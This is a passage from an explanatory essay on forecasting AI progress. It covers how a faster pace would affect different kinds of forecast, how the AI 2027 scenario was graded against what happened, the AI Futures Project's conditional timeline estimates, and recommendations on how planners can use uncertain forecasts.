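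### Which forecasts would survive

A higher pace would affect some kinds of forecast much more than others.

| Kind of forecast | Example | Effect of a higher pace |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | No signal will travel faster than light | None |
| Construction or waiting time | A new chip factory will take years to build | Little at first |
| Conditional statement | If production doubles, the cost will fall by a fifth | None, if the relationship still holds |
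| Date | AI will write all of a company's code by 2028 | The date moves with the pace |
| Product | One battery design will lead the market in 2031 | More rivals appear before the date |
| Social effect | A tenth of office jobs will disappear by 2031 | Depends on how fast people adapt as well |

The first three kinds are safer but not certain, since machines might design factories that are quicker to build. The conditional statement in the table is a version of Wright's law, which effectively measures time in units produced. If a speed-up doubled production sooner, the forecast would adjust by itself. But this works only if production causes costs to fall. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* cites researchers who found technologies that improved considerably although little had been produced. Wright's law would have predicted too little progress for these.

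Social effects are especially hard to forecast because they depend on at least two speeds: how fast technology advances and how fast organisations adapt to it. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, while a study in Denmark found that such tools had hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. Companies may need years to reorganise their work around a technology that people started using in weeks. If technology sped up fourfold and organisations didn't speed up at all, a forecaster who assumed that both had sped up fourfold would expect the social effects far too soon. Very capable machines might also help organisations adapt, in which case the speed of adaptation would depend partly on the speed of technological progress.

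Some evidence for this ordering comes from *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop that Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. When the AI Futures Project checked it in August 2026, technical progress was running at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. The largest numerical error was about how important AI would seem to the public. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and the group found no sign of this. Its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind the best American ones was close to the measured gap of about seven. The technical forecasts held up better than the social and political ones, though this is a single scenario, graded by the group that wrote it.

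### How AI forecasters deal with an uncertain pace

Surveys used to ask simply for dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reported 164 completed responses from people attending three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would be able to do 90 per cent of paid human tasks within 25 years, and 99 per cent of them within 50 years. The survey also asked whether the computing power used to train AI would keep growing as fast as it had, but it didn't ask for different dates depending on the answer. A respondent who expected a speed-up and one who expected a slowdown could therefore give the same date for different reasons.

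The AI Futures Project now says that its forecast dates apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government stepping in to slow it down. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this. Its documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, while some of its forecasters were assuming there would be none.

The group also uses its old scenario much as the change-of-clock model uses the old trend, keeping the order of events and changing the speed. At 75 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60 per cent, in early 2028. Stating the order and the speed separately, rather than combining them in a single date, lets readers who disagree about the speed work out their own date.

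Even so, the dates have been unstable. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. By August, three methods based on programming speed, company revenue and the length of the tasks AI can do gave similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same few people chose the numbers for all three methods, and the group accepted that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Brendan Halstead, another of the group's forecasters, thought the model understated the uncertainty, so he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent to allow for things it might have left out.

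Sarma and colleagues want planners to rely less on dates. They rate trends in computing power and investment as robust signals, and specific dates and forecasts of economic effects as weak ones. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they have proved. They recommend using forecasts to choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences, then preparing for several of them. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how the speed of progress would change under a different policy, because a government that knows only that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening can't tell whether it can do anything about it.

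Planners would then watch for signs of which scenario they were in. Sarma and colleagues suggest, for example, that planners should reconsider any scenario with slow progress if AI automates more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, because AI systems have already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and governments did not change their policies much. They also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

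A conditional forecast is harder to prove wrong. If governments or companies slow AI development and no automated coder appears by 2030, nobody will be able to say whether the AI Futures Project's dates for the fastest feasible pace were right. Forecasters could reduce this problem by giving a date for each of several measured speeds and the probability of each speed. Some of those dates could never be tested, but the probabilities could be scored once the actual speed was known.
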